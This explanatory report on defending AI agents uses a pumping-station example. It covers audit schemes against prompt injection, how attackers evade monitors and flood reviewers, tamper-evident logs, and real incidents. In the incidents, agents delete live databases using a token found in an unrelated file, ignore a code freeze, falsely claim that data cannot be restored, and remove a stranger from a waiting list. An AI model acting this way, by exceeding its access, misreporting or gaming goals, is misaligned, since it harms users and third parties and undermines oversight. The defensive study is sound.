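Exempting local reads from audit did not change the number of successful attacks. Dropping the rules about order let through about two more attacks per hundred, but with local reads exempt, it reduced the share of blocked tasks from 23.2 to 8.8 percent. External reads still had to be audited, because attack success rose from 2.0 to 5.8 percent when Shavit also exempted web fetches in the version that checks order.

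This supports strictly checking the station's work orders and pump changes while letting the agent read the sensor history without those checks. The history still needs its own access rules, since an attack that leaks data only through reads would evade this audit.

#### What 8.8 percent means in a working day

Suppose an organisation gives its agents 500 harmless tasks a day. At a block rate of 8.8 percent, the audit stops

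500 × 0.088 = 44 tasks a day.

The sample was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 14.5 percent corresponds to about 18 to 73 tasks. If every call were audited, the figure would be about 156.

But the full workload is larger than 44. The 4.3 percent attack rate holds only if flagged calls don't run either, so somebody has to review them. Flags and blocks together affect 25.4 percent of tasks, or 127 a day. At three minutes each, reviewing one call per task takes more than six hours, most of a person's working day. If one further task a day contains a real attack, the reviewer sees about 127 false alarms for each true one, and people are likely to stop reading them under those conditions.

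A second model can take over some of the reviewing. Shavit gave such a model the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the flagged call, but none of the text that tools had returned, so planted instructions could reach it only through a call's arguments. It released 7 of the 28 harmless calls that the version with exempt reads had stopped, and none of 226 harmful calls. On one set of plans, this lowered the share of affected tasks from 27.6 to 21.1 percent, or from 138 to about 106 a day. Shavit didn't test attacks written to persuade the second model.

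#### An old model and a replay

These figures come from replayed logs, not from agents working under the audit. In the replay, an agent always gives up after a blocked call, although a real one might find another route to the attacker's goal or the user's. Shavit doesn't claim better results than a built-in AgentDojo defence that picks permitted tools before the agent starts. In tests with live agents, that defence let 6.5 percent of attacks succeed and didn't reduce the number of harmless tasks completed.

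The model in the logs also dates from 2024. Shavit ran a small live pilot with GPT-5.2, in which the planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs and the agent never followed it. With no successful attacks to prevent, Shavit didn't run the version with the audit. The results from the logs therefore show what the audit would do for an agent that attackers can easily mislead. For a current agent, most of the measured benefit may disappear while the false alarms remain. An audit of writes can still catch mistakes that no attacker caused.

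### Holding an action until its purpose is clear

All these checks require a decision as soon as the agent proposes a call, when a legitimate step and the first step of an attack may look the same. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) postpones the decision until the action would become irreversible.

In one design, the whole agent runs in a small virtual machine with a monitor at its edge. Every file change and network request crosses this edge, whether it came from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. The monitor releases an action if its destination, recipient or command came from a trusted source and its data is allowed to go there. It refuses anything an explicit rule forbids. Everything else waits for a person or a separate model to decide, and neither can overturn the monitor's refusals.

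How an action can wait depends on what it affects.

| Kind of effect | What happens while it waits | Example at the station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Can be staged** | the monitor applies it to a copy that only the agent sees | editing the maintenance schedule |
| **Can be delayed** | the monitor holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply | filing a work order |
| **Can only be blocked** | the agent stops, because it needs the real answer | fetching a manual from the web |

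In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a web guide instructs a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the project. Many legitimate guides do the same. Kairos puts the script in the staged copy and lets the agent continue. When the script runs, it tries to send a private key to an outside address, and the policy blocks the request. Given this evidence, the deciding model discards the script as well. A monitor that had to decide immediately would have had to forbid all such scripts or risk leaving this one in the project.

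Sistla and colleagues' Tether also holds file changes in a temporary layer, but it decides whether to make them permanent at the end of each command, whereas Kairos can wait through several of the agent's steps before deciding.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. The agent completed 85.1 percent of harmless tasks, about as many as without a defence. A strict version, which refused every action that would otherwise have waited, completed only 42.7 percent and was not measurably safer. The policy alone released 83 percent of actions in harmless runs, so the second model seldom had to decide, and the extra decisions increased token use by 18 percent. Because the benchmark's tools are simulated, the test measured these decisions rather than the virtual machine.

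Waiting works less well when later steps build on an action that hasn't happened. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos lowered attack success from 37.8 to 1.7 percent, but it also lowered the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed from 55.5 to 37.1 percent. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90 percent of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent. If the monitor later refuses an action, it can discard the staged files, but it has to tell the agent that they are gone because it can't erase the agent's memory of making them.

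Attackers who rewrote their text over six rounds succeeded in 8.8 percent of cases, compared with 52.4 percent against an undefended agent. The remaining successes came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions. The deciding model mistook those instructions for the user's. The Trident team also found this confusion impossible to rule out.

If the virtual machine and the monitor work, Hempel and colleagues can guarantee that nothing leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is entirely hostile. They can only measure whether the monitor releases the right things, which depends on the policy and on the model or person who decides. The monitor recognises trusted values by comparing text, so it can't distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one.

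A station can delay a pump command, but the agent should wait for the real reply, because a placeholder sent in the meantime would be dangerous. If the monitor sent a reply saying that pump 2 was already running faster, the agent would see the old flow rate in the next reading and might report a blocked pipe.

### Comparing a decision with the machine

Rules about sources and permissions can't ensure that a proposed action makes physical sense. An agent that is allowed to order repairs and uses only values from the station's own sensors may still order one for a healthy pump. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) adds a check based on how machines wear out.

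ConfGuard checks an agent that maintains jet engines in a simulated dataset. A program uses sensor readings to estimate how many more operating cycles an engine will last. The agent reads this estimate and the relevant manuals, then orders immediate maintenance, orders an inspection or does nothing. An attacker can plant text in a manual or slightly alter the sensor readings, so ConfGuard has a check for each attack.

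The first check comes before the agent sees the estimate. An engine's remaining life can't increase without a repair, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. ConfGuard compares each new estimate with the last 30 it accepted for the same engine. If the change exceeds what wear can explain by more than a set tolerance, the case goes to a person.

The second check comes after the agent has decided. ConfGuard puts a range of about 28 cycles on either side of the estimate and applies a fixed rule:

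- order maintenance now if the top of the range is below 25 cycles;
- do nothing if the bottom of the range is above 60 cycles;
- inspect the engine in all other cases.

If the agent's decision differs from the rule's, ConfGuard gives the agent one chance to correct itself and then calls a person. Suppose the estimate is 70 cycles, with a range of about 42 to 98, and a forged service bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate replacement. A check on the number alone would find nothing wrong, because the agent reports the 70 truthfully. ConfGuard rejects the order because the rule calls for an inspection.

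#### How the two checks performed

With the open model Qwen3-14B as the agent, planted text changed 29 percent of decisions when the rule was only in the prompt, and none with both checks in place. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that this zero follows from the design, because they count an attack as successful only if it changes the decision that the second check compares. Forged text that changed a part number or an appointment but not the urgency still succeeded in 16 percent of cases with the checks, compared with 18 percent without them. Adding a check on where those values came from reduced the 16 percent to zero.

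Altered sensor readings led to harmful decisions in 54 percent of cases without the checks and 12 percent with both. With only the second check, the figure rose to 88 percent. The false readings had produced a false estimate, and the check forced the agent to follow it, even where the agent would have cautiously chosen an inspection. Strictly enforcing a rule can therefore lead to more harmful decisions if an attacker controls the rule's input.

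The first check is harder to defeat than a fixed range of plausible values. An attacker who knew all the thresholds and had one attempt could trigger a false repair for 52.9 percent of readings from healthy engines under the fixed range, and for 4.6 percent under ConfGuard. ConfGuard called a person for 2.7 percent of harmless readings, within its target of 5 percent. An attacker who shifted the estimate slightly over repeated attempts, so that each accepted value made the next one look normal, could raise the false repair rate to 63.8 percent. The rate fell to 48 percent when ConfGuard instead compared estimates with a reference that it reset only at an inspection every 25 cycles.

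#### Attacks on the reviewers

An attacker may also want the check to raise alarms. When Arunkumar and colleagues altered sensor readings to look as implausible as possible, ConfGuard sent 96.1 percent of decisions to people. If a maintenance planner needs half an hour per case, as they assume, 500 decisions a day would produce about 480 cases and 240 hours of work, enough to fill the eight-hour shifts of thirty planners.

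ConfGuard makes no wrong decision in this attack, but the people who handle its alarms can't keep up. They may stop maintaining the engines on time or start approving cases unread. A sudden rise in alarms across many machines is easy to notice, so a station should treat it as a possible attack and have a procedure for working without the agent.

### A change of pump speed, step by step

Suppose the agent has read the supplier's false claim that pump 2 wears out quickly below 1,400 revolutions per minute. The pump is running at 1,200, and the agent proposes raising the speed to 1,450. The station runs a certified procedure of the kind Clark and Wilson described on a computer inside the control network. Only this procedure holds the credential for the pump controller.

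1. **The agent proposes.** It calls a tool that adds "pump 2, 1,450, to prevent wear" to a queue. The queue software attaches a note that the session has read an outside ticket.
2. **The procedure checks the form.** It accepts a pump number and a speed between 900 and 1,500. It ignores the agent's explanation, so no wording can influence it.
3. **The procedure reads the live gauge.** The tank is 55 percent full, and the level is steady. If the pump stopped, the tank would fill by 10 percentage points a minute, so at 1,200 the pump must be removing 10 points a minute.
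4. **The procedure predicts the result.** If flow is proportional to speed, the pump would remove 10 × 1,450 / 1,200, or about 12.1 points a minute. The level would then fall by about 2.1 points a minute and reach the lower limit of 20 percent in 17 minutes. Below that limit, the pump might run dry.
5. **The procedure refuses.** Its rule is that the level must stay between 20 and 90 percent for at least 30 minutes. It returns this reason to the agent.

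The procedure has stopped a harmful change without anyone needing to determine whether the supplier was lying. Its prediction is rough because when a pump that lifts water to a height slows down, its flow falls by a larger percentage than its speed. A real station would use a measured curve.

The agent may now propose 1,300. At that speed the level would fall by only 0.8 points a minute and take 42 minutes to reach the limit, so the proposal passes and goes to the duty operator. The operator's screen shows the old and new speeds, the live level and the note about the outside ticket. An approval covers only this pump and this speed, can be used once and expires after five minutes.

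Before sending the command, the procedure reads the gauge and repeats the prediction, because the level may have changed while the operator was deciding. It then marks the approval as used, changes the pump's speed gradually to avoid a pressure wave, and reads the speed back from the pump. If no confirmation arrives, it alerts the operator and doesn't try again.

The change to 1,300 is still unnecessary, since the supplier's claim is false. The calculation can't detect this, because a slightly faster pump is physically harmless. The station will waste the electricity unless the operator reads the note and asks why a supplier's ticket should set the speed of a pump.

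## Audit logs

Suppose the duty operator approves the change to 1,300 revolutions per minute without reading the note about the supplier's ticket. A month later, an engineer sees a higher electricity bill and wants to know why pump 2 has been running faster. The pump controller stores the current speed but not the reason for it. An audit log is a record of who did what and when, kept so that those it records can't alter it. With one, the engineer could trace the new speed to the operator's approval, the agent's proposal and the ticket.

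The log wouldn't have stopped the change, because a log prevents nothing by itself. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that many security systems detect fraud afterwards rather than preventing it directly, and provide evidence for a court, whose penalties discourage further attempts. Penalties may deter an insider from misleading an agent, but they are unlikely to deter the agent itself.

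A log can also help people reverse a change, if it includes the old value. An engineer can restore a pump's earlier speed from the entry "pump 2 from 1,200 to 1,300", but not from "pump 2 to 1,300". The agent may need restoring as well. When a harness discards a mistaken line of work, it can delete the text from the session, but the server that runs the model may keep intermediate results computed from that text. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which these stored results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding them fixed every case, so the log entry for a reset should include whether the server rebuilt them.

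### What each record needs

A typical server log might contain only "maintenance agent, set speed, success", which is not enough for the engineer to explain the change to pump 2.

| Part of the record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| **Agent** | maintenance agent, session 88 |
| **Person it acted for** | the engineer who started the session |
| **Call and arguments** | propose a speed: pump 2, from 1,200 to 1,300 |
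| **Source of the instruction** | the engineer's request; outside ticket 502, read earlier |
| **Policy decision** | passed the level check; duty operator approved it once |
| **Result** | pump confirmed 1,300 |

Each record also needs a time from the harness's clock. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. If three agents share a key, the log shows only that one of them, or someone who stole the key, acted. If a harness uses the same database account for all employees, the database's log contains only that account, so the harness has to record which employee made each request.

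The source of the instruction behind a call is the hardest part to record, because the harness can only list the texts the model had received before the call. The model's own account of which texts mattered doesn't help, because it may be inaccurate about what the model read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness write every record. The harness also has to label each tool result with its origin when the result arrives, instead of relying on any origin given in the text. In one study they cite, a single planted line defeated a simple check of origins in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

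The policy decision should take into account how many times the agent has used an approval. After a crash, a harness may resume a task and issue a new single-use token for a step that has already run, so one approval leads to two work orders. A count kept outside the model's text prevents this.

Many existing logs lack these details. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed recorded agent sessions through a rule checker. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times, so the checker could only flag risky kinds of action. It caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

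### Why reads belong in the log

A write usually leaves a trace in the system it changes, but a read may leave none. If a technician discovers that a note beside a sensor reading contained a password, the station's staff need to know which sessions read the note and who received their answers. Investigating any other leak through a read-only agent, such as Ocean's disclosure of peer reviews, requires the same information. Shavit's audit lets local reads run without a check, but a harness can still record them, because recording a read doesn't delay legitimate work the way blocking it does.

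Records of reads also help to explain later writes. Without a record that the agent read ticket 502, the engineer would find only that it proposed a higher speed "to prevent wear". Once somebody shows that the supplier's claim is false, the station can also use these records to find every session that read the ticket and check the work orders those sessions filed. The station should keep a copy of the ticket as the agent received it, because the supplier may edit it later.

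When an agent has a memory, this search has to extend across sessions, so each memory's record has to point to the text it came from. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the original session for as long as the memory exists, because otherwise the memory can't be traced to its source.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a company's update agent to "clean up" while it installs a patch, and the agent deletes the firewall logs. The company loses evidence of what passed through its firewall. If the agent's own audit log were on the same file system, the agent could delete that too, including the record of the insider's request.

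The agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs. They also want software to hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. In the update agent's case, a reviewer could have approved the patch and refused the clean-up. The harness's log would then show who had asked for both.

The harness can log an agent's activity by sending each entry to a separate machine, using a credential that permits adding entries but not changing or deleting them. In Lampson's matrix, the harness's cell for the log would contain only "add". An agent that stole this credential could insert false entries, but the true ones would remain.

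The log also has to be separate from the session history, which the harness may shorten to save space or roll back to undo a failed attempt. Otherwise, undoing an attempt would erase the evidence that the agent had made it.

### A hash chain with three entries

Someone who controls the log machine could still edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short value, and even a small change to the text normally produces a different value. In a hash chain, each value depends on the current entry and on the previous value:

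*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ)

Here *e*ₖ is entry number *k*, *h*ₖ is its hash and *H* is the hash function. Suppose each entry contains only a new speed for pump 2, and *H* multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the speed and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 7.

| Entry | Speed | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 1,200 | 31 × 7 + 1,200 = 1,417 | 417 |
| **2** | 1,300 | 31 × 417 + 1,300 = 14,227 | 227 |
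| **3** | 1,250 | 31 × 227 + 1,250 = 8,287 | 287 |

Now somebody changes the speed in the second entry to 1,450. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 31 × 417 + 1,450 = 14,377, so the hash should be 377, but the log shows 227. If the forger also replaces 227 with 377, the third entry's hash is wrong, because it should now be 937 instead of 287. The forger has to recalculate every later hash to make the log consistent again.

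This toy function is easy to defeat. A speed of 2,300 in the second entry also gives 227, so that change would go unnoticed. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. Even with SHA-256, a forger who controls the whole log can change the second entry and recalculate the hashes from there on. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original final hash (287 in the toy example) from somewhere the forger couldn't reach.

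Schneier and Kelsey took the hash chain from Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents and added a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine shares its first key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for each new entry, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. The attacker can't reverse the hash function to recover earlier keys, and so can't forge codes for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log.

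### What a valid chain can't show

Schneier and Kelsey's method detects changes to old entries but can't prevent somebody from deleting them. They note that preventing deletion requires hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. The method also doesn't protect entries written after a break-in, because the attacker then controls what the machine logs. A careful attacker might log a fake attack hours after the real one to mislead investigators about when the break-in happened.

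The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. If the maintenance agent reached the pump controller without going through the harness, the harness's log would have no entry for the change, and all its hashes would still match. The hashes would also match if the log recorded "Pump confirmed 1,300" while the pump was standing still, because the chain doesn't check whether an entry was true when it was written.

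Outside copies solve part of this problem. The station could send its latest hash to the water company's head office. Nobody at the station could then rewrite earlier log entries without causing a mismatch with the head office's copy. Schneier and Kelsey also describe machines that periodically enter each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so a forger would have to alter several logs.

The witness protects only what the station logged before it last sent a hash. If the agent produces 200 entries a day and the station sends a hash after every 1,024 entries, a forger could rewrite or remove about five days of history. For a quiet station, it makes more sense to send a hash every hour or immediately after each change to a pump.

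Finding omitted entries requires a second record from a different source. The pump controller, for example, can record every speed change in its own log. If that log shows a change to 1,300 at 14:07 and the agent's log has no matching call, the change may have been made by another route, such as an operator's panel, or the agent's logging may have failed. For this kind of reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

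### Telemetry that agents can verify

Agents often read the second record too. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a new telemetry format for AI agents that diagnose faults. Telemetry is the measurements and status messages that systems send out about themselves. The format records what happened to the monitored systems, not what the agent did, though an entry can point to the agent task that caused a change.

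An agent reading an ordinary log can't tell whether the absence of errors means that all was well or that some messages were lost. The log format from He and Yu numbers the records and groups them into signed batches, each containing the hash of the previous batch. A store outside the main log keeps signed copies of the latest hash. When an agent requests the records for a period of time, software checks the chain and reports whether the data is complete, cut off at the end, altered or missing a part.

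If the data is complete and shows no fault, the agent can conclude that the trusted instruments recorded none, but one may still have happened. For example, if the vibration sensor on pump 2 is unplugged, a bearing could fail while the log of the other sensors stays complete.

He and Yu tested this on two simulated online services. They asked agents 60 times whether a healthy part of the system had failed while a neighbouring part was having problems. The agents wrongly blamed the healthy part in 26.7 percent of cases with ordinary formats and in none with the new format. The researchers also altered or deleted stored records in 500 trials, and the software detected every change.

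The format also keeps free text, such as error messages, in a separate store that the agent opens only when it needs to. Of 50 instructions planted in such text, 31 misled an agent that read structured logs in a common format, and none misled an agent that used the new format. The agent using the new format never opened the separate text in 48 of its 50 trials. This supports giving the maintenance agent its numbers and notes through different tools. However, the tested models date from 2024, and current ones would probably resist more of the attacks in either format.

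### Logging more than tool calls

In their November 2026 paper on the agent's own record, Shah and Kathrotia argue that a list of tool calls misses much of what goes wrong in long tasks. Their harness also writes a record whenever it moves information, for example when it adds a tool result to the model's input, summarises old text, saves a memory or passes a task to another agent. A summary might drop the rule "never change pump 1 at night". The later call to change pump 1 would look normal in a list of tool calls, but a record of the summary would show that the rule had disappeared.

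The test used 240 runs, with a fault introduced into half of them. The faults included planted text with a false origin, lost instructions and an approval used twice.

| What the log covers | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the exact step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Standard tracing of agent activity** | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| **Tool calls only** | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
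| **All movements, checked by ordinary code** | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| **All movements, with added checks by a model** | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The researchers chose faults of the kinds their records were designed to capture, so a station shouldn't expect to detect 98 percent of real failures. The experiment is more useful for showing which parts of a record matter. When the researchers removed the links between each piece of text and its source, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. When they instead removed the approvals and the links to saved states, it fell to 65 percent.

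These records contain identifiers, hashes and labels. The full text goes into a separate store, and the hash shows whether anyone has changed it since. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a task with a thousand records produces about half a megabyte. Most kinds of record took around 15 to 20 microseconds to write. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space, because a screen may look different a moment later and the harness has to keep the image. A thousand screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

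### Finding the entries that matter

Even when each record is small, there are too many for people to read. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each record would need nearly three hours for a task with a thousand records. Shah and Kathrotia use the example of a million such tasks a day, which would produce about half a terabyte of records. An attacker can also flood the log with harmless events to hide a harmful one, and Shah and Kathrotia leave this problem open.

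Software therefore has to select which entries people see. The station could have the software report every pump change, every refused call and every work order that followed an outside ticket, and leave the other entries for investigations. Simple rules like these catch only the kinds of misuse that somebody anticipated. The agencies also suggest looking for unusual patterns and for differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did.

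Misuse may not look unusual, though. Nothing in the procurement agent's log raised an alarm, and every entry could have been accurate. To recognise the fraud, a reviewer would have needed to know where the requests came from, or to compare the payments with evidence the agent didn't produce, such as a warehouse's delivery records. The maintenance agent's false work orders would look just as ordinary until a crew reported finding nothing wrong with the pump.

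A second model can read far more entries than a person, but it has the same difficulty if the log contains only actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

When several agents work together, the reviewer may have to reconstruct an event from several incomplete logs. Running the task again may not help, because a model can respond differently to the same request. The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents. Such a log can show which agent passed on a false claim, but not who should answer for the damage when the supplier wrote the claim, the operator approved the change, and a manager decided that the agent should read tickets.

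### Logs as a target

A detailed log can contain everything the agent was allowed to read, including passwords and private data. Anyone who can read the log then has the agent's reading rights without using the agent. The log therefore needs its own access rules, which should limit reviewers to the parts they need. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each entry has its own encryption key, so the trusted machine can let an auditor read some kinds of entries but not others.

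Replacing text with a hash doesn't always hide it. If an entry contains the plain hash of a whole-number pump speed between 900 and 1,500, anybody can hash all 601 possible speeds and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can test this way without the secret key. Investigators still need some of the original text, which belongs in an encrypted store with restricted access.

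Keeping the text separately also lets the station delete personal data. Removing a technician's name from a chained entry would break the chain, but the station can delete the text from the separate store and leave its hash in the log. The auditor can then verify that the entry is original, but not what the deleted text said. Deleting text can conflict with the need to explain what an agent did, so the station has to decide in advance how long to keep each kind.

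### The record-keeping duty in the EU

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which a system poses a risk, and must help its provider and the organisation using it to monitor how it works. Other articles require both to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

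The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published that July, postponed it. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to another law firm, Garrigues.

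Annex III includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water. An agent that only explains a pump's power consumption probably isn't one, but an agent that the station relies on to warn of an overflow might be, even if it has no permission to control the pumps. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or an outside witness, so a station could meet its wording with a log that an administrator can edit undetected.

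## Incidents with agents that could write to live systems

Between July 2025 and August 2026, agents with write access deleted data from three live databases and removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Nobody involved has blamed a planted instruction, so the agents apparently did the damage while working for honest users. Most of the evidence comes from those users and the companies whose systems the agents reached, and some of them had reason to blame each other.

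### Replit's agent and a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building a web app with the AI agent of Replit, a platform for developing and running software. He had been instructing the agent for nine days, and Replit also hosted the app's database of executive contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, quotes a news report on the case.

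Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze. SFist (2025) reports on his screenshots, in which the agent wrote that it had also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes first.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduces, writing that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which a finished app relies on. The agent therefore had write access to live data while it was still building the app. The freeze was only an instruction and did not remove any of the agent's permissions.

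The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier state. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, whereas the report in the Alicante post credits Replit with the recovery. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

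During the freeze, the agent had no reason to write to the live database, so a read-only credential would have prevented the deletion without blocking any permitted work. For the rest of the project, it needed a separate database for development. Within days, Replit began separating the two automatically and added a planning-only mode. But the separation protects the live database only if the agent can't get a credential that works on it.

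### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. It already had a staging environment, where developers try out changes, and a production environment for its customers. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how an agent got from staging to production on 24 April 2026.

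The agent belonged to the coding tool Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it came across a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume it deleted held the production database. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

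#### Two descriptions of one token

No one had given the agent the token for its task. Crane had created it to add and remove custom web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a long-lived token with access to everything in the customer's account.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have made a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited and that each is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, which a customer can limit further to one environment. He concedes, however, that Railway's sign-up flow for tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

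Both have a point. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but the only way Abdelwahab describes to limit it to one kind of operation is a login system meant for outside apps. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token for that environment alone might still have allowed the deletion. Crane needed a token that could only edit domains. A read-only token wouldn't have worked, because adding a domain is a write.

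The agent's staging task required no access to production. If the token had been stored where the agent couldn't read it, the deletion request would have failed.

#### Thirty hours without the data

When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the Saturday helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

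On Sunday Crane reported that Railway had recovered the data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes him as saying that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. For more than a day, however, nobody could tell Crane whether he would get the data back. A station that relies on a supplier's backups should find out in advance who can restore them and how long that takes, preferably by doing a trial restore.

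#### Which repairs address the cause

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the agent sent its request straight to Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. Anderson's panel would have objected that the system didn't invoke the safeguard on every access. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes and also delays the deletion of backups. An agent with too powerful a token could still take a database offline, but the database's owner could restore it.

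Crane also wants suppliers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, fails this test because an agent can type a name too. Approval by text message or email would work as long as the agent can't read the messages.

Railway's MCP server, which Abdelwahab recommends for connecting agents, limits only the agents that use it. Its fixed set of tools supposedly makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but Cursor's agent could run commands and had found a token on disk, so it could have bypassed the server. Railway's Guardrails feature wouldn't have helped either, because its two current policies cover public web addresses and network proxies, not deletion.

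Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules both required the agent to avoid destructive actions. Crane gives great weight to what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce the deletion request, which is better evidence than a model's account of its own conduct.

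### A comparison that erased a live database

In July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 destroyed the database of a developer's personal website. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab.

The developer, who was redesigning the site's comparison pages, connected the agent directly to the live database and let it read the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content without asking. At one point the agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the live one.

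The command reset all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It rebuilt the structure from an outdated description, so two tables missing from that description disappeared altogether. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that the database was gone and that it was to blame. The developer recovered much of the lost content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild and refill the site.

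This accident is a good argument for enforcing the read-only limit in the database. A person or classifier judging the command by its name would probably have taken it for a read, since its purpose is to compare. Even someone who knew that it empties a scratch database would have had to notice which address the agent had entered to catch the mistake. A database role with only read rights would have blocked the command from emptying the tables.

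The comparison required no change to the live data, so a read-only credential and a disposable database would have been enough for it. The developer also wanted the agent to make repairs, which require write access. The agent could have tested the repairs on a branch of the database, and the developer could then have read the finished script and run it. Antipov similarly recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and confirmation before any command that deletes data or changes the database's structure.

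### The gym's waiting list

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported on a man named Andrew whose AI assistant had interfered with a gym's booking system. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Andrew first asked for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the system and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The system didn't prevent one customer from cancelling another's reservation, so the assistant removed a stranger from the list.

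According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), Andrew asked the assistant to undo the removal, and it replied that it couldn't add the person back. Because the assistant could remove other customers but not restore them, the removal was a destructive call in Kovalenko and Redchych's sense, and the assistant should have asked first.

The evidence is weaker than for PocketOS, where the customer and the supplier have both described the event. Here it comes mainly from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products and showed ABC News his conversation with the assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice the next day, but it also relies on the ABC report.

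A read-only assistant could not have booked a class for Andrew, because booking requires write access. The assistant needed permission to change his bookings but no one else's. In Lampson's matrix, each reservation would be a separate object, and Andrew's row would contain "cancel" only for his own. Only the maker of the booking software could enforce that, by checking that whoever cancels a reservation owns it. This check would have protected the stranger's reservation from dishonest customers as well as from the assistant.

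ASD classes the behavior as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal goal in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially those that may affect other users. Andrew had already agreed to move up the waiting list, so approval would have helped only if the request had stated that the agent would remove another customer, which he might have refused.

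The pumping station would have the same weakness if its work-order queue let any caller cancel any order. An engineer might ask the agent to get pump 2 repaired sooner, and the agent might cancel the job ahead of it. The station's matrix allows the agent only to add orders, so the queue would reject the cancellation.

### Anthropic's evaluations on the live web

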